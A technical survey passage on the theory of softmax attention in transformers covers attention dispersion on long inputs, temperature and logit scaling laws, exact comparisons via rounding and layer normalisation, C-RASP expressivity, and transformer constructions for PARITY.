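### Bounded logits spread attention thin

Suppose the input has n tokens and all logits lie between −B and B. The numerator of a softmax weight is then at most e^B and the denominator is at least ne^{−B}, so no token receives more than e^{2B}/n of the attention. For any fixed B, this bound approaches zero as n grows, so a head that has to concentrate on a few tokens can't do so once the input is long enough.

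A type that makes up a fixed share p of the text doesn't have this problem, because it receives at least pe^{−2B} of the attention at every length. If a head compares two such types, irrelevant tokens have neutral values, and one type's lead over the other is a fixed share of the text, the margin also stays above a fixed level.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to every head in a transformer. It assumes a finite set of possible input vectors, continuous feed-forward layers and a temperature above zero. Continuous functions and weighted averages keep the vectors in a bounded region, so the logits in every layer are bounded too. At temperature 1, if the logits never differ by more than δ, every attention weight is below ε once the text has more than e^δ/ε tokens, an effect the paper calls dispersion.

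The result concerns "sharp" functions, whose output depends on a constant number of inputs. The maximum of a list is sharp because it equals one of the items. Averages and comparisons of two large counts are not sharp.

In the main experiment, a model with one attention head was trained to report a feature of the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. The table gives its accuracy on larger sets, averaged over ten runs, with and without a correction that lowers the temperature after training.

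| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Dispersion is probably only one cause of the decline. Items in larger sets came from the same distribution as items in smaller ones, so the largest item was closer to the next-largest items and harder to tell apart from them. In a head that counts token types, by contrast, the gap between types stays the same however long the text is.

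The correction chooses the temperature from the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Veličković and colleagues didn't set the temperature to zero because the wrong item sometimes has the highest logit and would then get all the attention. They fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2B with adaptive temperature on thirty algorithmic tasks, and this version did better than the ordinary one on nearly all the tasks. The method suits heads that should find one item, whereas a counting head should have high entropy because it has to spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it counts.

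How soon dispersion matters depends on the logit spread, δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.8 across those of Gemma 7B. With a spread of 5.7 and a text of that length, no token can get more than about 7% of the attention. But the widest spread in Gemma 7B was 32.7, and for that head the bound barely limits attention until the text exceeds 10¹⁴ tokens. The head's attention may disperse much sooner, since many tokens can have logits close to the highest.

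Length also affects heads differently depending on whether they select tokens by position or by symbol. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* compares a task that requires jumping back a given number of positions with one that requires finding a matching letter. Both a small trained model and real-world models could solve the letter task on much longer inputs than the position task. This suggests that counting heads, which select tokens by symbol, may cope better with long inputs than heads that select by position.

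### One symbol moves the output by about 1/n

The shrinking effect of a single token has its own theorem. Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that exchanging one input symbol other than the last changes a softmax transformer's final activation at the last position by O(1/n), that is, by at most a constant divided by n. The constant depends on the model's weights. Yang and colleagues, in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, list four assumptions behind the lemma:

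- The model uses softmax attention with a temperature that doesn't depend on n.
- The number of parameters and their values don't depend on n.
- The operations at each position, such as feed-forward layers, are Lipschitz-continuous, which means that they magnify a difference by at most a fixed factor.
- The position embeddings are bounded.

The proof bounds the change layer by layer. The activation at the exchanged symbol's position can change by a constant amount, because the skip connection passes the change on directly. Every other position receives the change through attention, with a weight of at most e^{2A}/(n − 1) if the logits lie between −A and A. Each layer multiplies the changes by a constant, and the number of layers is fixed, so the change at the last position remains of order 1/n.

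The constant in Hahn's bound is very large for realistic models. With k layers and one head per layer, the bound for a text of n tokens is C^{2k}/n times the change in the symbol's embedding, where C is more than 2e^{2A}. For a logit spread of 5.7, C is at least 600. With only two layers, the bound is smaller than the change in the embedding only when the text has more than 10¹¹ tokens. The lemma describes how the bound shrinks as the text gets longer, but it doesn't give the length at which a real model fails.

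The proof also assumes that every position attends to the whole text. With a causal mask, early positions average over only a few tokens, so an early change affects them strongly. Suppose one uniform head computes the share of 1s so far and a second averages these shares. Changing the first symbol from 0 to 1 raises the share at position j by 1/j, so it raises the second head's output by (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n. For n = 1,000 this is 0.0075, compared with 0.001 without the mask. With more layers the bound gains further factors of ln n, but it still goes to zero as n grows.

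When the counts in MAJORITY are nearly equal, changing one symbol can change the answer, and the lemma implies that the outputs for yes and no are close together. In exact arithmetic, a threshold between them can still always give the right answer, so the lemma limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy. Hahn measures confidence by cross-entropy, which is 1 bit when a model assigns each answer a probability of one half. Proving comparable limits on accuracy would settle a major open problem in computational complexity.

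PARITY is the extreme case, because changing any symbol of any string changes the answer. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer that solves PARITY with perfect accuracy and checked it on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. For even n, its final score is 2 tanh(c)/n² if the number of 1s is odd and −2 tanh(c)/n² if it is even, where c is a positive constant. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5000004.

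MAJORITY is easier, since most strings are not close to a tie. Among random strings of length 1,001, only about 5% have a lead of one. But a typical lead in a random string of length n is only about √n, so the shares of 1s and 0s typically differ by about 1/√n. This difference is about 0.03 at length 1,001 and shrinks as the string gets longer.

### Four ways round the lemma

Each way of avoiding the lemma gives up one of its assumptions.

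- Temperature scaling multiplies the logits by a function of n before the softmax, so that a single token can keep a fixed share of the attention.
- Unbounded position embeddings contain numbers that grow with the text, such as i² or n. They can enlarge the logits in the same way without changing the softmax. The lookup that finds a count by its position can use either method.
- Rounding moves approximate values back to exact ones, which removes small errors before they spread. The necessary precision may grow with n, however, and then the feed-forward network has to grow too.
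- Layer normalisation can magnify an arbitrarily small difference to a fixed size if its denominator lacks the small stabilising constant that implementations add.

Yang and colleagues calculate that a ReLU network with ℓ layers of width m can round to p bits only if (2m)^ℓ is at least 2^p. Rounding to 20 bits, enough for about a million different values, therefore takes more than 500,000 hidden units in one layer, or at least 512 in each of two layers.

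Chiang and Cholak tested temperature scaling on FIRST, the task of deciding whether a string starts with a 1. They describe a simple head that gives the first symbol a logit c above the rest, but the other symbols' values also push the answer towards yes or no. The first symbol is certain to determine the answer only if c > ln(n − 1), because otherwise the other symbols together can outweigh it. This is the neglect condition with a single counted token. If the other symbols have neutral values, the answer is correct at every length, but confidence still falls as the string gets longer.

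As this analysis predicts, transformers trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than chance on strings of length 1,000. Models trained on longer strings gave the first symbol more attention and did better, though not perfectly. When Chiang and Cholak multiplied the logits by ln n, the models reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000 for every training length tested, from 10 to 300.

The same change helped in a small English-to-Vietnamese translation experiment. It raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 11.4 to 12.4 for models trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. The change made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths.

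A factor of ln n is enough for FIRST, because the exponential in softmax turns it into a factor of n, but it isn't enough for MAJORITY. A uniform head returns the same average at any temperature, so one vote moves the output by 1/n. If a second layer used this output in its logits and multiplied them by ln n, one vote would move them by about (ln n)/n. To give one vote a fixed effect on these logits, the factor must grow in proportion to n. The lookup by position does this with its temperature of 1/n.

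Yang and colleagues argue more broadly that a fixed difference between yes and no requires some activation to grow by a factor of n, and that their own temperature of 1/n is therefore about as high as one should expect. But a temperature of 1/ln n, which is higher, is low enough for FIRST, so their conclusion about temperature doesn't hold for every task.

### How closely softmax follows hard attention

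To replace average-hard attention with softmax, a designer needs to know how large the gap γ must be. The available bounds depend on different assumptions about the other logits.

The most general bound, which Yang and colleagues take from Edelman and colleagues (2022), limits the summed differences between the weights to 2ne^{−γ}. It allows any number of tokens to share the maximum logit and assumes only that every other logit is at least γ lower. The gap of ln 8N, which keeps the output error within 1/4 for values between 0 and 1, rises from 9.0 for a thousand tokens to 15.9 for a million.

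The factor of 8 includes a factor of 2 for safety. Both sets of weights sum to 1, so the total weight some tokens gain equals the total that others lose. For values between 0 and 1, the output error is therefore at most half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, and a gap of ln 4N is enough.

Such a construction depends on the maximum length N. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues explicitly allow this dependence, but they distinguish it from a construction with one set of weights for all lengths and ask authors to state how the number of parameters grows with N. Hahn makes the same distinction. For any fixed maximum length, some transformer can solve the task perfectly, but its size or the size of its weights must grow with that maximum.

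If the logits fall by at least γ with every step away from one position, the bound of 4e^{−γ} applies instead. For values between −1 and 1, setting γ to ln 16, or about 2.8, keeps the error within 1/4 at every input length. This helps heads that look up tokens by position, but not heads that count tokens.

An error of 1/4 is also too large for a close comparison of counts. With values 1 and 0, a lead of one can put the output as little as 1/(2n) above the threshold. To guarantee an error smaller than that, the general bound requires a gap of ln 4n², or 15.2 for a thousand tokens. The exact condition for neglecting irrelevant tokens requires a gap of only 6.9. The general bound is much looser because it ignores the fact that there are many counted tokens, which together keep most of the weight.

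For whole transformers, Yang and colleagues take a model with average-hard attention, keep all its weights, and replace the attention in every layer with softmax at temperature τ. Let γ be a gap that holds in every layer for inputs of length n, and let x be the size of the largest entry in the input embeddings, or 1 if that is larger. Their Theorem 26 states that the final outputs can be brought as close to the originals as any chosen inverse power of n if 1/τ is of order

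(1/γ) ln(nx/γ).

The proof tracks how errors pass from one layer to the next. If the inputs to a layer are off by ε, its outputs are off by at most

Kx(ne^{−γ/τ} + xε/τ),

where K depends on the model but not on n. The term with the exponential is the new error from using softmax. The other term is the old error, which a low temperature magnifies. The temperature must therefore be low enough for the new error to shrink faster than the later layers can magnify it.

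Yang and colleagues warn that the bound hides a constant that depends exponentially on depth, because both the activations and the errors can grow by a fixed factor in every layer. In the last step of the proof, however, these quantities appear inside a logarithm, so for a fixed length, the 1/τ that the proof requires grows only about as fast as the square of the number of layers.

The size of the gap γ matters more for long texts. In a first-layer head that distinguishes token types, γ is constant, so 1/τ only has to grow as ln n. In a lookup by position, γ can be as small as 1/n, and the theorem then requires 1/τ to grow as n ln n. For programs in S-RASP, a language for describing transformations of strings, the known constructions have gaps of order 1/n³, so the requirement rises to n³ ln n. Constructions that round to exact yes-or-no values after each step keep errors from building up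 across layers.

### Letting the logits grow with length

If a head's gap has to grow with the text, the model can multiply the logits by a suitable factor instead of relying on wide gaps from the start. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, uses the factor s ln n, where each head learns its own s. Replacing e^{z} with e^{(s ln n)z} = n^{sz} gives a token with logit z the weight

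n^{sz} / Σ n^{sz_j}.

With Scalable-Softmax, a token's weight approaches 1 as the text grows if its logit exceeds all others by more than 1/s. If all logits lie within a range smaller than 1/s, every weight approaches 0. A head can therefore learn both to concentrate and to average, depending on its logits. In Nakanishi's illustration, one token has logit 3, all others have logit −2, and s is 0.43. Among ten tokens, that token's weight is about 94% with both ordinary softmax and Scalable-Softmax. Among a thousand, it falls to 13% with ordinary softmax but rises to 99.96% with Scalable-Softmax.

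Nakanishi found the logarithm by experiment. A language model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for each context length n up to 1,024 tokens, and these multipliers closely followed a₁ ln n + a₂ for constants a₁ and a₂. Nakanishi then trained more models of the same size on about 419 billion tokens each. Those with Scalable-Softmax had a slightly lower training loss, by about 0.008, with only 144 extra parameters.

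The differences on longer texts were much larger. Scalable-Softmax kept the test loss low up to about ten times the training length. It could still find a seven-digit number hidden in a text of that length, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. In texts of 8,000 tokens, the standard model put hardly any of its attention on the number. Switching a trained model to Scalable-Softmax helped, but much less than training with it from the start.

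Part of this advantage may come from a change Nakanishi made before these tests, raising a setting of the models' rotary position encoding to 50 times its training value without further training. This harmed the standard model even on short texts, so the comparison measures robustness to the change as well as resistance to dispersion.

### Why the proposed growth laws differ

Other researchers have proposed multiplying the logits by √ln n or (ln n)² instead of ln n. From a thousand tokens to a million, ln n doubles, so the three laws increase the logits by factors of 1.4, 2 and 4. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by counting competitors. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose logit lies within t of the highest, including the highest itself. The critical factor is

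Λ = max over t > 0 of (ln N(t))/t.

If the factor β that multiplies the logits is much smaller than Λ, the weights of the top two tokens become indistinguishable as the text grows. If β is much larger, a single token receives all the attention. This is because N(t) tokens with logits within t of the top logit can together match the top token's weight only if N(t) is at least e^{βt}. A few tokens with logits close to the top can therefore matter as much as a huge number with logits far below it.

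Each law corresponds to a different arrangement of logits:

- If all competitors lie a fixed distance Δ below the top, then Λ = (ln n)/Δ, which gives the law ln n.
- If the logits are random numbers from a normal distribution, the highest one moves away from the bulk as the text grows. Its distance from the average is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, and Λ grows only as √ln n.
- If the distance to the competitors shrinks as 1/ln n, then Λ = (ln n)². The context-extension method YaRN uses this law because it multiplies both queries and keys by a factor that depends on ln n.

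Hayase and Karakida's experiments also led to different exponents. They ran the language model Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens and varied the exponent of ln n. The model uses an exponent of 1 by default, but its predictions were best with exponents between 2 and 2.5. They also repeated Nakanishi's experiment with learned multipliers on a model with 124 million parameters, where an exponent of 0.4 to 0.5 fit best.

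This second result conflicts less with Nakanishi's than it seems. Nakanishi fitted a₁ ln n plus a constant, while Hayase and Karakida fitted a power of ln n without a constant. Over the range of their fit, 64 to 1,024 tokens, a straight line in ln n can match √ln n to within 1%, so it is hard to tell the two formulas apart from the data. They differ substantially only on much longer texts.

Random keys can lead to yet another scaling law. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a fixed query and n independent random keys on a sphere in d dimensions, with the dot products multiplied by β. Only keys whose dot product with the query is within about 1/β of the largest possible value get substantial weight. These keys lie in a small patch around the query. Their expected number is of order nβ^{−(d−1)/2}, which stays constant when β grows as n^{2/(d−1)}.

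At that rate, a few nearest keys share the attention. If β grows faster, the nearest key gets all of it, and if β grows more slowly, the head averages over more and more keys. In three dimensions, β must grow by a factor of a thousand when the input goes from a thousand tokens to a million. In 64 dimensions, it needs to grow by a factor of only about 1.25, which is less than under any of the logarithmic laws. Bruno and colleagues conclude that the rival laws reflect different geometries of the logits and don't contradict each other.

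Neither theory applies directly to a counting head, where thousands of tokens should share the highest logit. These tokens are at distance zero from the top, so Λ is infinite and no factor can separate them. The head should weight them equally, so this is the correct behavior. Only the irrelevant tokens require a larger factor. If their logits lie γ below those of the counted tokens and their values are no further from the threshold, a factor of (ln n)/γ keeps their combined shift below one vote at every length.

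Like a lower temperature, this factor magnifies any difference between the counted types, but by an amount that changes with length. The trained Count01 head slightly favours 1s over 0s. If its logits are scaled so that the gap between the 0s and the 2s is always ln n, a 1 weighs 1.10 times as much as a 0 in a text of a thousand tokens and 1.21 times as much in a text of a million. With values of 1 for the 1s and 0 for the 0s, and a threshold that is right for a thousand tokens, the answer for a million tokens would change at about 91 ones per 100 zeros instead of at equal counts.

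## Getting a definite yes or no, and chaining comparisons

A head that compares two counts can return a positive number for yes and a negative number for no. In a long text, both numbers may be very close to zero. This is harmless if the comparison is the last step, because the output layer only uses the sign. It is a problem when a later layer has to use the answer, for example to count the positions where the answer was yes.

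Balanced brackets are the standard example. A string is balanced if it has as many closing as opening brackets and no prefix has more closing than opening ones. With a causal mask and a BOS token, a uniform head returns (closing − opening)/(i + 1) at position i. Any position where this number is positive violates the second condition. For the string `())(` the numbers are −1/2, 0, 1/4 and 0. If a second layer averages them with the 0 at BOS, the result is −0.05, which is negative even though the third position violates the condition.

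Setting negative numbers to 0 before averaging prevents this cancellation, but the signal stays tiny. In a text of 999 brackets whose only violation is at the end, the difference there is 1/1,000, and the average over all positions is one millionth. If the violation were marked with exactly 1, the average would be 1/1,000. The raw differences also can't be used to count violations, because one surplus bracket adds 1/2 at position 1 and 1/1,000 at position 999.

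### Rounding with a feed-forward layer

If the answers are already roughly right, two hidden units can clean them up. The function

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2 ReLU(x − 3/4)

is 0 for every x up to 1/4 and 1 for every x from 3/4 upwards. If a softmax head returns 0.9 instead of 1 because some attention leaks to other tokens, the next layer still receives exactly 1.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use a version that rounds any number within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that value. It requires an extra feed-forward step after attention, so each layer of their original design becomes two. They point out that the method relies on having few permitted values, because the feed-forward layer grows in proportion to the number of values. The method therefore suits yes-or-no answers better than counts.

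Rounding also requires a wide gap between yes and no, which close comparisons lack. In a string of 999 symbols, a uniform MAJORITY head returns 0.4995 for 499 ones and 0.5005 for 500. The function f turns these into 0.499 and 0.501. Each application doubles the distance from 0.5, so ten applications are needed to reach 0 and 1. A single layer with a slope of about 1,000 would also work, but its weights would depend on the maximum length.

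No fixed feed-forward layer can give a definite yes or no at every length, because ReLU networks compute continuous functions, which can't jump at zero. *The Transformer Cookbook* by Yang and colleagues therefore lists comparisons with zero as approximate only. It also advises against treating positive numbers as true and all others as false, since even negation would then require a jump.

### Stretching the difference with layer normalisation

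*Counting Like Transformers* gives a comparison that works at every length with one set of weights. The network tests whether C₁ ≤ C₂ at position i in four steps.

1. Uniform attention returns C₁/(i + 1), C₂/(i + 1) and, from the BOS token, 1/(i + 1).
2. The feed-forward layer forms (C₂ − C₁ + ½)/(i + 1). Counts are whole numbers, so the numerator is at least ½ for yes and at most −½ for no. A tie counts as yes.
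3. The same layer clips the result to the range from −½/(i + 1) to ½/(i + 1). Every yes is now exactly ½/(i + 1) and every no is −½/(i + 1).
4. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of all numbers at the position and divides by their standard deviation. The model stores each number together with its negative, so the mean is 0. All the numbers have the same size, so the division turns them into +1 and −1.

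The formula printed in the paper subtracts another ½ before clipping, so it gives 0 on a tie instead of a yes. The paper's version for hidden units gives a no on a tie. Clipping the number from step 2 directly, as above, gives a yes on a tie.

The clipping must apply to every value stored at the position, including the counts, or the values would differ in size. It preserves earlier yes-or-no answers, but it turns the counts into +1 or −1, so the original counts are lost. The construction therefore makes every comparison that needs a count in the same layer that computes the count.

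The last step assumes layer normalisation without ε, the small stabilising constant that implementations add to the variance. PyTorch sets ε to 10⁻⁵ by default. The table shows what happens to a yes when ε is included.

| i + 1 | Before normalisation | After, ε = 0 | After, ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.845 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.156 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 1 | 0.016 |

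Beyond a few hundred tokens, the answer again shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/i. A steeper rounding layer after the normalisation can restore it, but only up to some maximum length.

### What limited precision adds and removes

Computers store activations with a limited number of bits. The effect on a comparison depends on where the model rounds and in which direction.

Rounding can replace layer normalisation. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, study transformers that store each attention output as a multiple of 2⁻ˢ and always round down. A uniform head computes the difference between the counts, divided by the text's length. If this value is negative, rounding makes it −2⁻ˢ or less, however long the text is. Otherwise it stays at 0 or above, so a feed-forward layer can separate the two cases. With s = 8, for example, −0.001 becomes −0.0039. The method needs rounding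 down because rounding to the nearest value, the usual rule in floating-point arithmetic, would turn −0.001 into 0, the same result as a tie.

The head also must not round intermediate values when it computes the average. If it stored each weight as a multiple of 2⁻ˢ, a uniform weight of 1/n would round down to 0 once n exceeded 2ˢ, and the head could no longer attend to anything. Yang and colleagues therefore leave the sums inside attention unrounded and round only their quotient.

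Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits instead of a fixed step size. A difference of 0.001 stays nonzero on its own in all the common formats, but it can be lost to rounding when the skip connection adds it to a larger number. The table gives the distance between neighbouring numbers that each format can store.

| Format | Step just above 1 | Step just above 64 |
|---|---|---|
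| bfloat16 | 0.0078 | 0.5 |
| Standard 16-bit | 0.00098 | 0.0625 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000012 | 0.0000076 |

In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, a lead of one gives a difference of 0.001. Rounding erases this difference when it is added to an activation of 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, or to an activation of 64 in either bfloat16 or float16. A designer can prevent this by having the head write to a reserved coordinate that starts at 0.

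Rounding can also erase a small lead if the model stores the two shares separately before subtracting them. In a text with 501 As and 500 Bs, both shares round to 0.5 in bfloat16. A head that assigns +1 to each A and −1 to each B does the subtraction within the average and returns 1/1,001, which bfloat16 can store. With 5,001 As and 5,000 Bs, separate shares both round to 0.5 even in float16, the standard 16-bit format.

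Brösamle and Eckstein avoid small differences by keeping every activation at −1, 0 or 1. They calculate that bfloat16 is then enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, whereas rounding can break earlier constructions at short lengths, even with 32 bits. However, the depth and width of their transformers grow with the logarithm of the context length. Their heads also never count by averaging, because tokens that tie for the highest logit all carry the same value.

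Their experiments suggest that precision isn't always what limits performance in practice. Six-layer transformers trained to solve Sudokus by writing out a search did badly when the search took up to 16,384 tokens. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit activations had almost no effect, but adding two layers fixed the problem.

### C-RASP and the bracket program

Once each comparison gives a definite yes or no, later comparisons can use the results of earlier ones. *Counting Like Transformers* describes such chains in C-RASP, a small programming language based on an earlier one called RASP. A C-RASP program is a list of lines, and each line has a value at every position i of the text.

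Some lines produce a yes-or-no value by testing which symbol is at position i, negating or combining earlier yes-or-no values, or comparing two counts. Other lines produce a whole number. Their basic operation is to count the positions up to and including i where an earlier line's value is yes. Programs can also add and subtract counts, take the smaller or larger of two, or use a yes-or-no line to choose between them. The program accepts or rejects the text based on the last line's value at the last position.

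Seven lines are enough for balanced brackets. The table runs them on `())(`, which has two brackets of each kind but is not balanced.

| Line | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | Computed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O: number of opening brackets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | attention layer 1 |
| C: number of closing brackets | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | attention layer 1 |
| V: is O < C? | no | no | yes | no | feed-forward layer 1 |
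| B: is O = C? | no | yes | no | yes | feed-forward layer 1 |
| X: number of positions where V is yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | attention layer 2 |
| M: is X = 0? | yes | yes | no | no | feed-forward layer 2 |
| D: are M and B both yes? | no | yes | no | no | feed-forward layer 2 |

At the third position, attention layer 1 returns 1/4 for O and 2/4 for C. The condition O < C is the same as O + 1 ≤ C, so the feed-forward layer computes (2 − 1 − ½)/4 = 0.125. This equals the clipping limit, and layer normalisation turns it into +1. At the fourth position, both shares are 2/5, so the feed-forward layer computes (2 − 2 − ½)/5 = −0.1, which becomes −1.

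Attention layer 2 averages the answers to V over BOS and the four brackets. One answer is +1 and four are −1, including BOS, which the construction sets to no. The average is therefore −0.6. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives 0.2, which is X/5. To test whether X ≤ 0, the next feed-forward layer computes (0 − 1 + ½)/5 = −0.1, so M is no and the program rejects the string. At the second position, M is yes because the prefix `()` is balanced.

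A single layer without positional encodings can't check whether brackets are balanced. The strings `()()` and `)(()` have the same counts and the same last symbol, so the layer gives the same output at the last symbol of each, but only `()()` is balanced.

Each variable in this design takes up two dimensions, one for the number and one for its negative. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives twice the number of variables plus a constant as an upper bound on the required width, since storing variables in nearly orthogonal directions might take fewer dimensions.

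### What such programs can express

*Counting Like Transformers* proves that C-RASP is equivalent to a temporal counting logic. Temporal logics describe a position in a text by what has happened before it. In this one, #[F] is the number of positions so far where the statement F holds. The condition that no prefix has more closing brackets than opening ones becomes #[#[`)`] > #[`(`]] = 0. This formula has depth two because it nests one count inside another. Every formula of depth k compiles into a softmax transformer with at most k layers and no positional encodings.

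Nested counts can describe order as well as quantity. For example, a program can recognise strings of n a's, then n b's, then n c's. It counts the a's with no b or c before them and the b's with no c before them, checks that these counts include every a and b, and then compares the totals. The paper suggests, without proof, that C-RASP can't detect two adjacent a's or recognise balanced brackets of two different kinds.

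A fixed-precision transformer can also be translated into a formula. It has only finitely many possible activations, so a formula can express whether a given bit of a given activation is 1. Feed-forward layers then become finite lookup tables. For attention, the sum of a number over all positions is a weighted sum of counts, one for each bit. Multiplying out the softmax denominator turns the test of whether the head's output lies in a given rounding interval into linear inequalities between counts. The formula's size grows exponentially with the model's width.

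In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang and colleagues study transformers that round everywhere except inside attention, with a BOS token and no positional encodings. They show that such a transformer with k layers can recognise a set of strings if and only if a formula of depth k can define it.

They also prove that each additional layer increases what can be recognised. Consider strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with an a, such as aabbba, which has three blocks. Recognising the strings with exactly k + 1 blocks is possible with k + 1 layers but not with k.

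The proof treats a text as a path on a grid, with the number of a's on one axis and the number of b's on the other. Each innermost comparison in a formula is a straight line separating the points where it is true from those where it is false. A large enough grid always contains a big rectangle that none of these lines crosses. Fixing the beginning and end of the text so that its middle lies in this rectangle makes the innermost comparisons constant there, which reduces the formula's depth by one. Repeating this step leaves a formula of depth one, which gives the same answer whatever the order of the symbols in the middle. But swapping a's and b's there can change the number of blocks from k + 1 to k + 3, so the formula must give a wrong answer.

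Yang and colleagues tested the hierarchy on trained transformers without positional encodings. At each position, the model had to predict which symbols could come next. This task is easier than recognition because every training string is valid, and the theory predicts that k blocks require k − 2 layers. For four blocks, one layer reached 22% accuracy and two layers reached 100%. For eight blocks, where the predicted minimum is six layers, five layers reached 75%, six reached 95% and seven reached 100%. For twelve blocks, ten layers should be enough, but the trained models reached only 62%. The theory therefore gives the depth at which a solution exists, which may not be enough for training to find it reliably.

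### Products of counts

Every comparison in C-RASP is linear in the counts it uses. Sälzer and colleagues prove that C-RASP can therefore define only linear counting properties, combined with "and", "or" and "not" and with conditions on remainders. Their own construction goes beyond these properties by passing fractions from layer to layer without turning them into yes-or-no values.

Suppose we want to check whether n_A² > n_B in a text of twelve tokens: three As, eight Bs and one end marker. A uniform head computes the fraction of As, 3/12, at every position. A feed-forward layer then keeps this fraction at the As and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. It can do this exactly by computing ReLU(y − (1 − u)), where y is the fraction and u is 1 at an A and 0 elsewhere. A second uniform head averages the results to get (3 · 3/12)/12 = 9/144, which is n_A² divided by the squared length.

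To put the number of Bs over the same denominator, the network multiplies the share of Bs by the share of end markers in the same way, which gives 8/144. Since 9 is greater than 8, the answer is yes. A polynomial of degree d takes at most d attention layers. Sälzer and colleagues show that even with two layers, no algorithm can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts any text at all.

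Using these products makes the margin smaller. For degree d, the outputs can differ by as little as 1/(n + 1)^d, which is about a billionth for d = 3 and 1,000 tokens. Fixed-precision transformers of the kind equivalent to C-RASP can't express these products for texts of every length.

Sälzer and colleagues also trained transformers to check whether the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Accuracy was at least 99% on strings of up to 500 symbols and at least 94% on strings of 501 to 1,000. For large k, this is weak evidence that the transformers multiply. With k = 5, a transformer could classify every string with 244 to 1,000 b's correctly just by checking for at least four a's.

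### PARITY

MAJORITY needs one comparison, and balanced brackets need two layers of comparisons. C-RASP cannot compute PARITY (whether the number of 1s is odd) at any depth. On strings of only 1s, every symbol test has a constant answer from some length onwards, so every count either stays the same or grows by one with each symbol. Sums and differences of these counts then change linearly, so a comparison between two of them eventually stops changing. The same argument applies at each further level of nesting. The program's answer therefore stops changing on long strings, while the correct answer alternates with each added 1.

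Transformers that solve PARITY must use something C-RASP lacks, such as positional encodings or greater precision. In Chiang and Cholak's two-layer softmax transformer, the first layer counts the 1s and marks position k, where k is the count, with a small spike. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to even positions and another to odd ones, so comparing their outputs shows whether k is even or odd. The spike has height 1/n, and averaging divides it by about n again, so the model's final score shrinks as 1/n².

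Their positional encoding contains i/n, so it depends on the length of the text. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removed this dependence by adding a layer. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) then gave a four-layer construction with fewer special assumptions.

| Construction | Layers | Attention | What it requires |
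|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | softmax | an encoding that depends on the text's length |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | softmax, no mask | an encoding with no stated limit on its growth |
| *The Transformer Cookbook* | 2 | hard, causal mask | BOS and layer normalisation with ε = 0 |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | softmax, with or without a mask | an encoding that grows as a power of the position |

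The four-layer transformer uses a variant of looking up a count by its position. Its first layer splits the string into a fixed number of interleaved parts, so that 1s make up only a small share of each. The next two layers turn the number of 1s in each part into a number of order n¹⁰. In the last layer, this number makes the attention logit at the position equal to that part's count exceed all others by a margin that grows as n⁶. The value there is +1 for an even position and −1 for an odd one, and a feed-forward layer combines the results for all parts.

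The head's output is therefore close to +1 or −1 even for long texts. Kozachinskiy and colleagues argue that the polynomial growth makes the encoding usable at practical lengths, but the encoding still needs high precision. For n = 1,000, it includes numbers near 10³⁰ with a correction term of less than two parts in a million, which 16-bit formats would lose.

The same paper proves that one layer is never enough, whatever the positional encoding and even with unlimited precision. The proof uses average sensitivity, the average number of symbols in a random string that would change the answer if flipped individually. For PARITY this equals the string length n, because every flip changes the answer, while for MAJORITY it is only about 25 at length 1,001.

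In a one-layer transformer, each head's output is a ratio of two linear functions of the input bits. Multiplying out the denominators reduces the model's decision to a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of fixed degree. A theorem limits the average sensitivity of each inequality to about √n, up to logarithmic factors, so for long enough strings the whole model's average sensitivity is below n, the average sensitivity of PARITY. Two layers are therefore the minimum for PARITY, although the known two-layer constructions depend on assumptions that the four-layer one avoids.

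Under constant precision, no fixed number of attention layers is enough to solve PARITY without intermediate tokens. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, considers models that round both attention weights and activations. AC⁰ circuits can simulate such models, but they can't compute PARITY. To solve it, a model that uses only attention must write a number of intermediate tokens that grows at least as a power of the input length before answering. A recurrent layer, which updates a stored state as it reads each token, can track parity without writing any.

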